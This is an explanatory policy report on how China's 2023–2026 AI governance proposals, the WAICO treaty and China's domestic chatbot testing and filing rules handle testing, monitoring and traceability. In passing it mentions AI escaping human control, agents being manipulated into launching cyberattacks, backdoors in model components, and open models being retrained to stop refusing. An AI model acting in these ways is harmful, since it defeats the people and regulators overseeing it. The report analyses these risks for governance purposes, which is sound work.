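# Oversight and Testing Language in China's Global AI Governance Proposals, 2023–2025

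## The four texts, their legal status and the words used to describe oversight

Between October 2023 and July 2025, the Chinese government made four proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide: the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative), the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance (the Declaration), the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan), and a plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) based in Shanghai. The first three are short statements of principle. The fourth has since become a treaty, which 29 states signed in July 2026.

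The texts call for testing AI systems and tracing what they do, but also insist on respect for national sovereignty. How these fit together matters for any international AI agreement that includes China, because members would want a way to check that the others are complying. The texts are brief and diplomatic, so much of their meaning depends on single words.

### Where the texts come from

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The same day, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) placed it alongside three earlier Chinese initiatives on development, security and civilization. The remarks listed five core components, including a system for testing and assessing AI according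 to risk. The full text followed two days later. The ministry's English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), runs to about 900 words, with a short preamble and eleven proposals. In it, "we" refers to China. The text calls on "all countries" to cooperate, and also welcomes companies, research institutes and individuals.

The Declaration came nine months later at the World AI Conference, an industry fair and diplomatic meeting that Shanghai has hosted every year since 2018. The English version, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), is dated 5 July 2024 and has roughly 1,000 words in five parts. Much of it is worded as a joint undertaking, with phrases such as "we agree", "we will" and "we resolve". But it names no signatories, whether states or companies, so the text alone does not show who agreed to what. It ends by looking forward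 to "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry.

The Action Plan has a similar gap. *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) states that the 2025 World AI Conference "published" the plan on 26 July. The plan has 13 points, is about 50% longer than the Initiative and addresses "all parties". It is the most practical of the three, covering data centres, energy use, technical standards and open-source software as well as safety. *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) lists it among several launches at the opening ceremony, alongside a collection of case studies and a disaster-warning system.

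Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in his speech at the same ceremony, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). It remained a proposal for almost a year. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced membership before July 2026. On 16 July, the day before the next conference opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

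That conference also produced the 2026 Chair's Statement. The version in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) opens with what "the Conference noted" and "recognized", followed by fifteen numbered points, most of which say what "we should" do. It carries no signatures. A chair's statement is usually the host's own summary, so the delegations do not have to approve each line. According to an account reposted by the brokerage Webull (2026), China, as host, summarised participants' views after "extensive consultation". MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reported the statement on 17 July, the opening day of a conference that ran until the 20th, so any consultation must have taken place by then. The statement is good evidence of China's position in mid-2026 but much weaker evidence of what the other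 delegations thought.

### What binds whom

A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to it, normally by having a representative sign it and later ratifying it. Ratification is the state's formal confirmation of its consent, often after its legislature has approved. The Initiative, the Declaration and the Action Plan have no signature page, no ratification and no date of entry into force, so no government, including China's, breaks international law by ignoring them.

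The texts still have some use because foreign negotiators can quote a government's public position back to it, particularly when the head of state announced it. China also continues to put the Initiative forward. China (2025) submitted it, in Chinese, as its contribution to a United Nations panel on science and technology that met in Geneva in November 2025.

Unlike the other texts, WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law, reports that under Article 15 it enters into force after only three ratifications. The standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, decided to ratify it on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify (曹 and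 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua). Public reports up to early December show no second ratification, so the agreement does not yet appear to be in force. Until it is, the general law of treaties requires signatories only to refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose.

Even if it enters into force, the agreement would not turn the three earlier texts into law. It sets up an organisation, and the obligations Magliveras describes are those of membership, such as paying an annual contribution.

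### Timeline

- **18 October 2023:** Xi Jinping announces the Initiative. The Foreign Ministry publishes the full text on 20 October.
- **July 2024:** The World AI Conference in Shanghai issues the Declaration.
- **22 September 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future, whose annex, the Global Digital Compact, the Action Plan later promises to help carry out.
- **26 July 2025:** The World AI Conference publishes the Action Plan, and Li Qiang proposes WAICO.
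- **26 August 2025:** The General Assembly sets the terms for two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first meets in July 2026, as Magliveras notes.
- **16 July 2026:** Twenty-nine states sign WAICO's founding agreement.
- **17 July 2026:** China issues the 2026 Chair's Statement.
- **30–31 July 2026:** Dominica signs the founding agreement, and then Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).
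- **6 November 2026:** China ratifies. On 9 November its Foreign Ministry gives the number of founding members as 38, one more than the July signatures add up to.
- **Early December 2026:** The agreement still appears to be two ratifications short of entering into force.

### Official versions and the weight of a verb

"Official" here means only that a Chinese government body published the text. The Foreign Ministry published the official English versions of the Initiative and the Action Plan, and Shanghai's Foreign Affairs Office published the official English version of the Declaration. The official Chinese version of the Initiative is the one China sent to the UN panel. None of the three statements has a clause, common in treaties, stating which language versions are authentic.

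The Chinese and English versions do not always match. One blog post, *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]* (2024), reprints the Initiative in Chinese next to an unofficial translation. Under the Chinese text, those who supply AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty, obey their laws and accept their legal jurisdiction. The official English omits the requirement to accept jurisdiction. Where the two differ, the Chinese is probably the better guide to what the drafters meant, and the English to what the ministry wanted foreign readers to see.

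In documents of this kind, the strength of a request depends on its verb. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a duty. The three statements rely on "should", "need to", "encourage" and "explore", which differ in strength. A call to establish a system is met only when the system exists, whereas a government can truthfully claim to be promoting its establishment for years without building anything. "Encourage" leaves the work to others, who may decline. "Explore" is weaker still, because a government can satisfy it by looking into an idea and then dropping it.

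Even the "we should" of the English Initiative is firmer than the original. In Chinese, seven of the eleven proposals begin with bare verbs (promote, uphold, develop, increase), with no subject and no word for "should". They all follow a single introductory phrase, "we propose". The translators added "we should" each time. English grammar more or less requires something similar, but the "we" in those sentences is not in the Chinese.

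### Testing an aircraft and inspecting a state

Several words for oversight are easy to confuse but differ in meaning, and civil aviation illustrates most of them. Testing means trying something out to see how it behaves, as when a manufacturer bends an airliner's wings on a rig and shuts down its engines in flight before it enters service. Assessment means judging what the results mean for safety, and it can also rest on a review of documents with no new test. The Chinese texts usually pair the two words. The Action Plan's English version uses "evaluation" where the Initiative's uses "assessment", but the difference does not seem to affect the meaning. Certification is more formal. An authorised body declares that the aircraft meets a published standard, and without that certificate the aircraft may not carry passengers.

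Monitoring follows a one-off test. Airlines and regulators keep recording defects and incidents for as long as the aircraft flies. Traceability means they can use the serial numbers on parts to trace a cracked bolt back to the factory. Oversight is the broadest term and covers a regulator's whole authority over the manufacturer, from approving the test programme to withdrawing the certificate.

A text can use "monitoring" without specifying who monitors whom. A developer may monitor its own product, a ministry may monitor a company, and an international body may monitor a ministry, but only the last raises a question between states. The official English version of the Initiative translates the Chinese word 监督 (*jiandu*) as "monitored", while the unofficial translation uses "supervised", which implies some authority over the thing observed.

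To arms-control negotiators, verification means checking whether a state is keeping a commitment, using evidence beyond the state's own word. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, governments declare certain chemical plants, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit them and compare what they find with the declarations. These visits are inspections, the form of verification in which outsiders gain access to sites, equipment or records. Other forms, such as photographing another country's missile silos from orbit, need no such access.

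An aircraft maker applies for its certificate and wants to pass, whereas a government that receives inspectors may have something to hide, and the procedure has to work even if it does. A country could therefore test every AI system on its territory well and still leave other countries unable to verify a promise it had made about AI. Test results might be useful evidence for verification, but only if outsiders could see them and had reason to trust them.

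### Four questions for every clause

These cases differ in who acts, what they act on, who sees the result, and what happens if the result is bad. The same four questions apply to any clause on oversight.

An airliner's manufacturer tests a new type of aircraft, and a national authority sees the test data and certifies the type. Foreign authorities may accept that certificate without repeating the work, which is called mutual recognition. If the results are bad, the authority refuses the certificate or later grounds the aircraft. An authority that accepts another country's certificate can still use its own judgement. In March 2019, China's aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before its American counterpart did.

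For the chemical inspection, the answers to all four questions are different. An international inspectorate checks whether a state is complying and reports its findings to an organisation whose members include other governments. A serious breach can be brought before the UN Security Council.

A clause in a political declaration often answers only one or two of the questions, and answers to the rest can't be inferred from it. For example, a call for testing that doesn't mention who receives the results is neither a promise to share them with foreign governments nor a refusal to do so.

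## What the texts say about testing, monitoring and tracing AI systems

All three Chinese statements issued between 2023 and 2025 have at least one clause on testing or assessing AI for risk. The table below compares the official English wording, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, with the Chinese wording in the texts China sent to the UN panel.

| Text | Official English | Chinese | Difference between the two |
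|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, fifth proposal (2023) | "promote the establishment of a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | 推动建立风险等级测试评估体系 | The Chinese has no subject |
| Declaration, part 2 (2024) | countries, "in light of their national conditions", to "establish a testing and assessment system" | 结合国情 … 建立风险等级测试评估体系 | None of substance; "we encourage" (我们鼓励) is in the original |
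| Action Plan, point 10 (2025) | "timely risk assessment" | 风险研判 | The Chinese means weighing up risks, with or without a test |
| Action Plan, point 10 (2025) | "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" | 建立人工智能风险测试评估体系 | The Chinese has no subject |
| Action Plan, point 9 (2025) | safety assessment of public-sector AI "should be conducted regularly" | 进行定期评估 | The Chinese implies that the public sector does it |

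The phrase 测试评估体系, "testing and assessment system", appears in all three texts, but the verb before it changes. The 2023 Initiative uses 推动建立, "promote the establishment of". The 2024 text uses 建立, "establish", but puts "we encourage countries" in front. The 2025 Action Plan uses 建立 without that preface, so judged by its verb, it has the firmest testing clause of the three. The English translation makes the clause sound firmer still by adding "we need to", which is not in the Chinese. The translation of the Initiative adds "we should" in the same way.

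Other changes weaken the clause. The Initiative and the Declaration both refer to 风险等级 ("risk levels"), while the Action Plan refers only to 风险 ("risk"). The older phrase is ambiguous in Chinese. It can mean that an AI system's risk level determines how much testing it gets, as in the official English translation, or that testing determines the risk level. Both readings require someone to define the levels, but under the Action Plan's wording, a country could build a testing system without risk levels.

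The texts still refer to levels in a related phrase, 分类分级管理, or tiered and category-based management. Under this approach, a regulator would sort AI systems by type, separating medical software from film recommendations, for example, and then by how serious the risk is. The Initiative uses the verb "carry out" for this approach, while the Action Plan and the 2026 Chair's Statement use the weaker "explore" (探索).

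The Declaration asks countries to build their own systems "in light of their national conditions", which lets each government decide how much of the advice suits it. The Initiative pairs testing with "agile governance", which usually means rules that officials revise quickly as the technology changes. The Declaration instead uses "agile" to describe the self-discipline norms that companies should write for themselves once governments have laws and testing in place.

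The English phrase "timely risk assessment" in the Action Plan suggests more testing than the Chinese does. The Chinese word, 研判 (*yanpan*), combines the characters for "study" and "judge", and Chinese officials use it for judging a situation. A panel of experts could do this through discussion alone. Point 9 uses the usual word for assessment, 评估, and is the only clause that calls for repeated assessment, though it gives no interval. It covers only AI used in public services such as health care, education and transport.

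### Who tests, and what follows a bad result

The Initiative's sentence on testing does not specify who should act. The next sentence gives "R&D entities" (研发主体), meaning companies and laboratories that develop AI, only the tasks of making AI more explainable and keeping it under human control. Under the Declaration, countries establish the testing system and can choose the tester, which could be a ministry, an accredited laboratory or the developer itself. The Action Plan is addressed to "all parties", which in its first point includes individual citizens. Point 9 is clearest about who should act, since public bodies are to have their AI assessed, but a hospital could comply by checking its own diagnostic software.

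The texts also leave open what should be tested. Outside point 9, the clauses refer to AI in general and do not distinguish between a model still in the laboratory and a product already on sale. That distinction matters because some dangers, such as theft of the model, can arise before release. The Initiative covers military AI separately in its third proposal, which calls for a "prudent and responsible attitude" from countries but does not mention testing.

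None of the testing clauses provides for sharing the results, so a country could follow them all and keep its findings secret. Point 12 of the Action Plan comes closer by encouraging leading AI countries to build platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments. Countries could hardly recognise each other's assessments without learning the outcomes, but the plan doesn't specify what they would share. It also calls for sharing information about threats. The Declaration commits its unnamed "we" to sharing policies and practices on testing, which a government could do without disclosing its findings.

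The texts state no consequence for failing a test. The Initiative calls for "rapid and effective response" and the Action Plan for "targeted prevention and response measures". Either phrase could mean taking a dangerous system off the market or only issuing a warning. The Declaration comes closest to a penalty, in a passage on strengthening "regulatory and accountability mechanisms". The Chinese there ends with 责任追究, which means pursuing those responsible after something has gone wrong. But the passage concerns the use of AI and is not linked to the testing clause.

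The Chinese texts also set no risk threshold. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the developer then has extra duties, including testing. Without a comparable threshold, two governments could both accept the Chinese clause and still disagree about how it applies to a given model.

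Much of this vagueness is typical of this type of document. The Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States and other governments endorsed at a British summit in November 2023, also sets no threshold or penalty. But it gives developers of the most powerful systems a particular responsibility for safety, including safety testing. China accepted that wording within two weeks of publishing the Initiative, so the Initiative's failure to say who should do the testing probably doesn't reflect an objection to naming developers.

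### Supervising technology and measuring it

The clauses on monitoring and tracing changed more than those on testing. The next table adds the English version of the 2026 Chair's Statement from Jiemian and the version of Xi Jinping's speech at the same conference from BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). People's Daily printed both in Chinese.

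| Text | English | Chinese | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative (2023) | "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | 可审核、可监督、可追溯 | AI technologies, built by R&D entities |
| Declaration (2024) | "reviewed, monitored and traced" | 可审核、可监督、可追溯 | AI technologies, with no builder named |
| Action Plan, point 10 (2025) | "traceability management systems" | 可追溯管理制度 | AI services |
| Xi's speech (July 2026) | "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | Not specified |
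| Chair's Statement, point 7 (July 2026) | "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems" | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | Not specified |
| Chair's Statement, point 9 (July 2026) | "behavior tracing and risk alert" | 行为追溯和风险提示 | AI agents |

In the first two rows, each Chinese term begins with 可, which works like the English suffix "-able". A literal translation would be "auditable, supervisable, traceable". These adjectives describe how developers should build the technology, and a system can have these properties even if no one ever checks it. So the clause would require a developer to keep the records an auditor would need, but it doesn't appoint an auditor.

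"Monitored" in the 2023 text and "monitoring" in the 2026 text translate different Chinese words. The 2023 word, 监督 (*jiandu*), has a sense of supervision. The 2026 word, 监测 (*jiance*), is used for tracking air quality or earthquakes, and means continuous measurement without implying authority over the thing measured. Someone reading only the English could conclude that China had repeated its call for monitoring, when this part of the text had in fact replaced supervision with measurement.

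The English translations of the 2026 texts differ in strength. In Chinese, Xi's speech and the Chair's Statement both introduce the monitoring phrase with 推动构建 ("promote the building of"), and the Statement adds "actively". The English Statement follows this closely, with "actively promote the development of", but the English speech uses "put in place", which describes completed work. It is also unclear from the Chinese texts whether 技术监测 means monitoring of the technology or monitoring by technical means.

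Traceability has a clearer history. In 2023 the texts described it as a quality of AI technology in general, and in 2025 they proposed a management system for tracing AI services, with the stated aim of preventing misuse. The Chinese word for "system" here is 制度, which means a set of rules or an institution, so the drafters had regulation in mind more than software. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a commentary by a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, connects this proposal with supervision over an AI system's whole life cycle. That goes a little beyond the text, which covers services and therefore not models that haven't yet been offered to users. By 2026 the drafters had applied tracing to the actions of AI agents and, in a separate point, to data.

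The Initiative calls on R&D entities to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Declaration and the Action Plan omit this phrase and refer only to "controllability", except for a line in the Declaration about human decision-making and supervision when people use AI to prevent AI risks. In 2026, the speech and the Chair's Statement both used the original Chinese phrase again (始终处于人类控制之下), but as a goal for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to achieve together rather than as a task for developers.

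### Frontier models and agents in 2026

Xi also told the conference that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion of the speech, identifies the explicit reference to loss of control (失控) as new. It notes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy, but that this term can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Loss of control is harder to read in those ways, and DigiChina takes it to mean AI systems going wrong. On that reading, Xi's sentence is the clearest statement in these texts that AI itself might escape control.

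The first half of the same sentence is weaker in Chinese than in English. The English says that oversight and governance must be "precise and effective", while the Chinese calls for precise judgement of their 尺度 (yardstick, or degree of strictness). An official could cite the Chinese wording to support a tougher rule or to oppose one that seemed too tough.

The Chair's Statement says more about specific kinds of AI. Point 8 warns that advances in frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems, threaten infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asks "global leading AI enterprises" to be prudent in research, fit large models with "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely. The Initiative had asked only countries to be prudent, and only about military AI, whereas the Statement asks companies to be prudent about civilian models.

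Point 8 is the most specific passage on powerful AI in the series, but it only partly answers the four questions. It addresses leading companies and concerns their large and frontier models, without defining "leading", "large" or "frontier". It does not call for the companies to test the models before release, show the results to anyone or hold back a model that proves unsafe. A company could fairly infer all of this from "ensure the safe deployment", since it can hardly know that deployment is safe without testing, but another company could infer much less.

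Point 9 covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as booking a trip or operating equipment. It calls for agents to have "clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries," along with tracing and alerts. For example, an agent with access to a company's accounts might be allowed to prepare payments but not send them, and a log would show what it did and on whose instructions. The English translation uses "must" for these requirements, but the Chinese verb is 应当, which the same translators render as "should" elsewhere in the Statement.

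Much of this point appeared earlier in China's domestic guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported on 8 May, ten weeks before the conference, that three Chinese authorities had issued guidelines treating agents as key forms of AI products and services. The Statement calls agents "new forms of AI products and services". Huanqiu's *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩* (2026), a commentary on the guidelines, describes them as China's first rules specifically for agents. It says that an agent needs broad permissions to operate a computer, so an error can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer, and that someone can manipulate an agent into launching a cyberattack.

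Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that autonomous agents got more attention at the conference than in the past, and that discussion focused less exclusively on harmful content from language models. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told the site that he had seen more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, particularly the risks from frontier models. So points 8 and 9 probably reflect what Chinese officials and experts were worried about that summer, and are weaker evidence of a plan for international oversight.

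### Regulators watching companies, or states watching each other

The most natural reading is that all these clauses describe either a property that AI should have, as the "-able" adjectives do, or work for each country's own regulators, as the Declaration's testing clause does. The history of the 2026 monitoring phrase also supports this reading.

That phrase comes from an April 2025 speech about China's own affairs, which Xi gave to the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, at a study session on developing and supervising AI. In the translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for better laws, policies and ethical criteria, and for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The Chinese report, as printed in Guiyang Evening News (2025), has the same characters for the quoted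 phrase as the conference texts fifteen months later. Xi's 2026 speech repeats the part about laws, policies and ethical criteria almost word for word as a description of what China does at home, but recommends monitoring, warning and emergency response to everyone.

The verb also changes slightly. Xi told officials at home to build the systems (构建), but abroad he proposed to promote building them (推动构建). This is what one would expect if he was recommending China's domestic approach to other governments. In the speech, he welcomed the creation of an international body, WAICO, as a milestone but gave it no role in monitoring.

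Point 7 of the Chair's Statement, on monitoring and emergency response to AI risks in general, does not describe these mechanisms as international, though it could have. Point 10, on terrorists and organised crime, does so when it calls for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale" (在国际上).

Some evidence, though, suggests that the testing system could be at least partly shared between countries. Chinese nouns don't show whether they are singular or plural, so the "system" in the Initiative and the Action Plan could be a single worldwide system or one in each country. Only the Declaration makes this clear, by assigning the task to countries. The Action Plan's testing clause leaves out the phrase "national conditions" and appears in a point that ends with a call for international cooperation on AI safety. *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang, 2025), a column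 by a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes each of the plan's 13 actions as "designed as a globally coordinated effort".

China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, published in September 2024 and aimed mainly at helping developing countries, is stronger evidence, though it is not one of the four proposals. It supports "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks" under the UN and "joint risk assessment" of AI research and applications. This work is clearly international, but "interoperable" suggests separate national systems that fit together, and the Chinese term for the joint assessment is again 研判, which means weighing up a situation. Scientists from several countries could do all of this by pooling published research, without entering anyone's laboratory.

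The word 监测 doesn't rule out international monitoring either. The treaty banning nuclear tests provides for a worldwide network of seismic and other stations through which states watch one another. The network's Chinese name, 国际监测系统, contains the same word. The treaty can use such a mild word because its other provisions specify where the stations stand, who runs them and which governments receive the data. The Chair's Statement has no such provisions, and none of the Chinese AI texts contains 核查 (*hecha*), the usual arms-control term for verification.

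*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. This memo is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which campaigns for an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development. It lists Xi's remarks on loss of control and technological monitoring among the signs that China wants to coordinate with others. The speech supports that claim, since Xi also called for a global governance framework based on consensus. The monitoring phrase adds little support, given where it came from, because a government can want an international agreement and still expect each member to monitor its own companies.

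This evidence supports the domestic reading, with one amendment. China has also proposed that countries study AI risks together, so the texts go beyond separate national tasks. The joint study would still be of the technology, and no testing or monitoring clause from 2023 to 2026 calls for checking a government's own conduct.

### Firmer, looser or more detailed

The wording on testing suggests that the language grew firmer, since it changed from promoting a system in 2023 to building one in 2025. Liang describes the move from the Initiative to the Action Plan as a shift from consensus to implementation. The 2026 texts then restored language on human control, added references to loss of control, and listed precautions for leading companies. Xi also delivered part of this message himself, which matters because officials throughout the Chinese system have to take his words as guidance.

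There is a good case for the opposite view, mainly because later texts dropped some of the earlier language. In 2025, the testing clause no longer mentioned risk levels, and tiered management became something to explore. The words "reviewed" and "monitored", in the sense of supervised, have not appeared since 2024. Neither has accountability, which the Initiative mentions in its proposal on ethics and the Declaration in its passage on regulation. The 2026 Chair's Statement also omits the call for a testing system. It keeps monitoring, warning and emergency response, most of which concerns AI already in use.

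The Statement's omission of the testing clause may be a smaller retreat than it looks, because it doesn't withdraw the Action Plan. Point 7 of that plan still includes tiered and category-based management, which would be hard to apply without some assessment of risk. The loss of accountability language is more significant because it happened in the Action Plan itself, a longer and more practical document that had room for it. The omission may still have been an accident of drafting, since the Action Plan gives far more space to data centres, open-source software and other means of spreading AI, and a reference to punishing those responsible would have fitted awkwardly there.

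Yao (2026), a researcher at Fudan, argues in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* that governance is moving from principles "toward more concrete objects and stages", and cites guardrails for models, limits on agents' authority and the tracing of their actions. This is accurate but incomplete. In 2023 the texts treated AI as one thing, and by 2026 they distinguished public services, frontier models, agents and data. Yao also warns against binding a changing technology with fixed rules and, though sympathetic to the Statement, doesn't present it as a step towards strict obligations.

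Between 2023 and 2025, the texts became much more specific about which systems raise concern and what could go wrong, but hardly more specific about who must test, who receives the results or what happens after a failed test. Point 8 is a partial exception because it assigns tasks to leading AI companies. That text would have been firmer if it had also required them to test frontier models before release and report the results to a regulator.

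Chinese officials continued to add detail at home after the conference. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in the *AI Safety in China* newsletter of 10 September that the country's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI with biology. A new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework followed that month.

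## What testing and filing mean under China's own rules

The international texts leave testing to each state, so China's domestic system is the best guide to what its officials mean by a testing and assessment system. It covers generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Each company tests its own model using a method from a national standard and reports to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI.

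These tests mostly concern what a model tells its users, including about politics. China addresses more extreme dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists build weapons or escapes human control, mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate series of guidance documents that companies are not legally required to follow.

### How a company gets a chatbot approved

The main legal basis for testing and filing is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other authorities issued in July 2023, three months before the Initiative. Conventus Law's commentary *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the Measures as directly governing these services, with technical documents supplying the practical detail.

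Article 17 of the Measures applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. It requires the provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The assessment duty comes from a 2018 internet regulation, which lets a company do the assessment itself or hire a third party and requires it to send the report to the CAC and the police. The filing duty comes from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. The company gives the CAC basic details of the algorithm and a self-assessment report, then receives a number to display on its service.

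The CAC has since added a more demanding filing for generative models themselves. Companies normally wait for it before opening a service to the public, so it works more like a licence than the word "filing" suggests. An app that only uses a model already on the CAC's list goes through a lighter procedure called registration.

For a company with a new chatbot, the process runs roughly as follows:

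1. The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" information, it must not use that source.
2. It builds a bank of test questions and a list of sensitive keywords.
3. It puts the questions to the model, or pays a testing firm to do so, and writes an assessment report.
4. It submits the report, the questions and the keywords to the CAC's provincial office, which can try out the model before passing the application to Beijing.
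5. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch.
6. After the launch, the company monitors what users type in and how safe the answers are, and repeats the assessment after any important update.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard for generative AI services, sets the requirements for data, testing and updates. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and developed from a February 2024 technical document, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the 2025 standard, as did companies that have to pass the tests, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

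The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks the standard as recommended, so companies may in principle ignore it. But one of its purposes, according to its introduction, is to support filing, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get its model onto the list of filed models.

### What the test questions cover

The standard sets these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Material | Minimum size | Updated | Pass mark |
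|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | None |
| Questions testing the content of answers | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of sampled answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | Refuses no more than 5% |

To test the content of answers, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random for people to mark and at least 1,000 for software to mark. At least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass. To test refusals, the assessor draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks.

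An answer fails if it contains any of 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. They also include separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as breach of copyright, and seven concern harm to individuals, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information.

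The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company with a bank of 2,000 can choose the subjects of the other 870. It could use them to ask about weapons or hacking, or to ask more about politics.

The bank of questions that the model should answer prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything that touches on politics. The standard requires these questions to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model has to answer nearly all of them. Its answers must still avoid the 31 risks, so the chatbot has to discuss these subjects within official limits.

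The 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers out of 1,000. All 100 could concern the same risk, because the mark applies to the whole sample. The standard counts the model's raw output, before any filter has removed or changed it, so users of the finished service should see fewer bad answers than the test found.

None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, meaning a harmful thing a model can do, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. An answer with instructions for making a weapon might fail under "endangering national security" or the catch-all entry for other illegal content. But a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent and refuses to do so would pass. A test for dangerous capabilities would measure what the model could do if someone got past its refusals. This difference matters especially for open-source models, which many Chinese companies publish,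 because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing.

### Who sees the results

Test results go to the company, any testing firm it hires and the authorities. The public can see which services are on the CAC's list but not how they scored, and the procedure doesn't provide for sharing results with foreign governments. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets regulators inspect a service and ask the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. It also requires everyone involved in assessments and inspections to protect state and trade secrets. This requirement would complicate any attempt to show detailed results to another country, though it doesn't make every test score secret.

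A company whose model fails before launch can fix it and try again, so the main penalty is delay. After launch, the authorities can issue a warning, order changes or suspend the service.

Officials described a more layered system in September 2026. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said the system combined companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. His remarks suggest that the existing checks do not yet cover some of what matters most for security.

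Article 2 of the Interim Measures also leaves a gap by exempting models that developers do not offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a very capable model and use it internally for months without filing it or putting it through these tests. Other laws, including those on data and cybersecurity, would still apply.

### Three editions of the Safety Governance Framework

TC260, a committee under the CAC that writes cybersecurity standards, published the first edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (v1.0) in 2024. The preface lists implementing the Initiative as a purpose of the document. In early November 2023, about two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, CAC bureau director Gao Lin proposed using it as a guide for drafting standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

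The Framework's English version repeats the Initiative's call for a testing and assessment system "based on AI risk levels", but presents this as a task for domestic governance. It does not define the levels. It also proposes registering AI systems above a threshold of "computing and reasoning capacities", without giving a figure. The guidelines call for developers to test their systems regularly and write detailed reports, but do not name a recipient for the reports.

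The same edition of the Framework contains a plan for a "traceability management system for AI services", ten months before similar wording appeared in the Action Plan. The Action Plan's wording probably comes from this domestic programme. If so, influence ran in both directions between the international and domestic texts, from the Initiative to the Framework and then from the Framework to the Action Plan.

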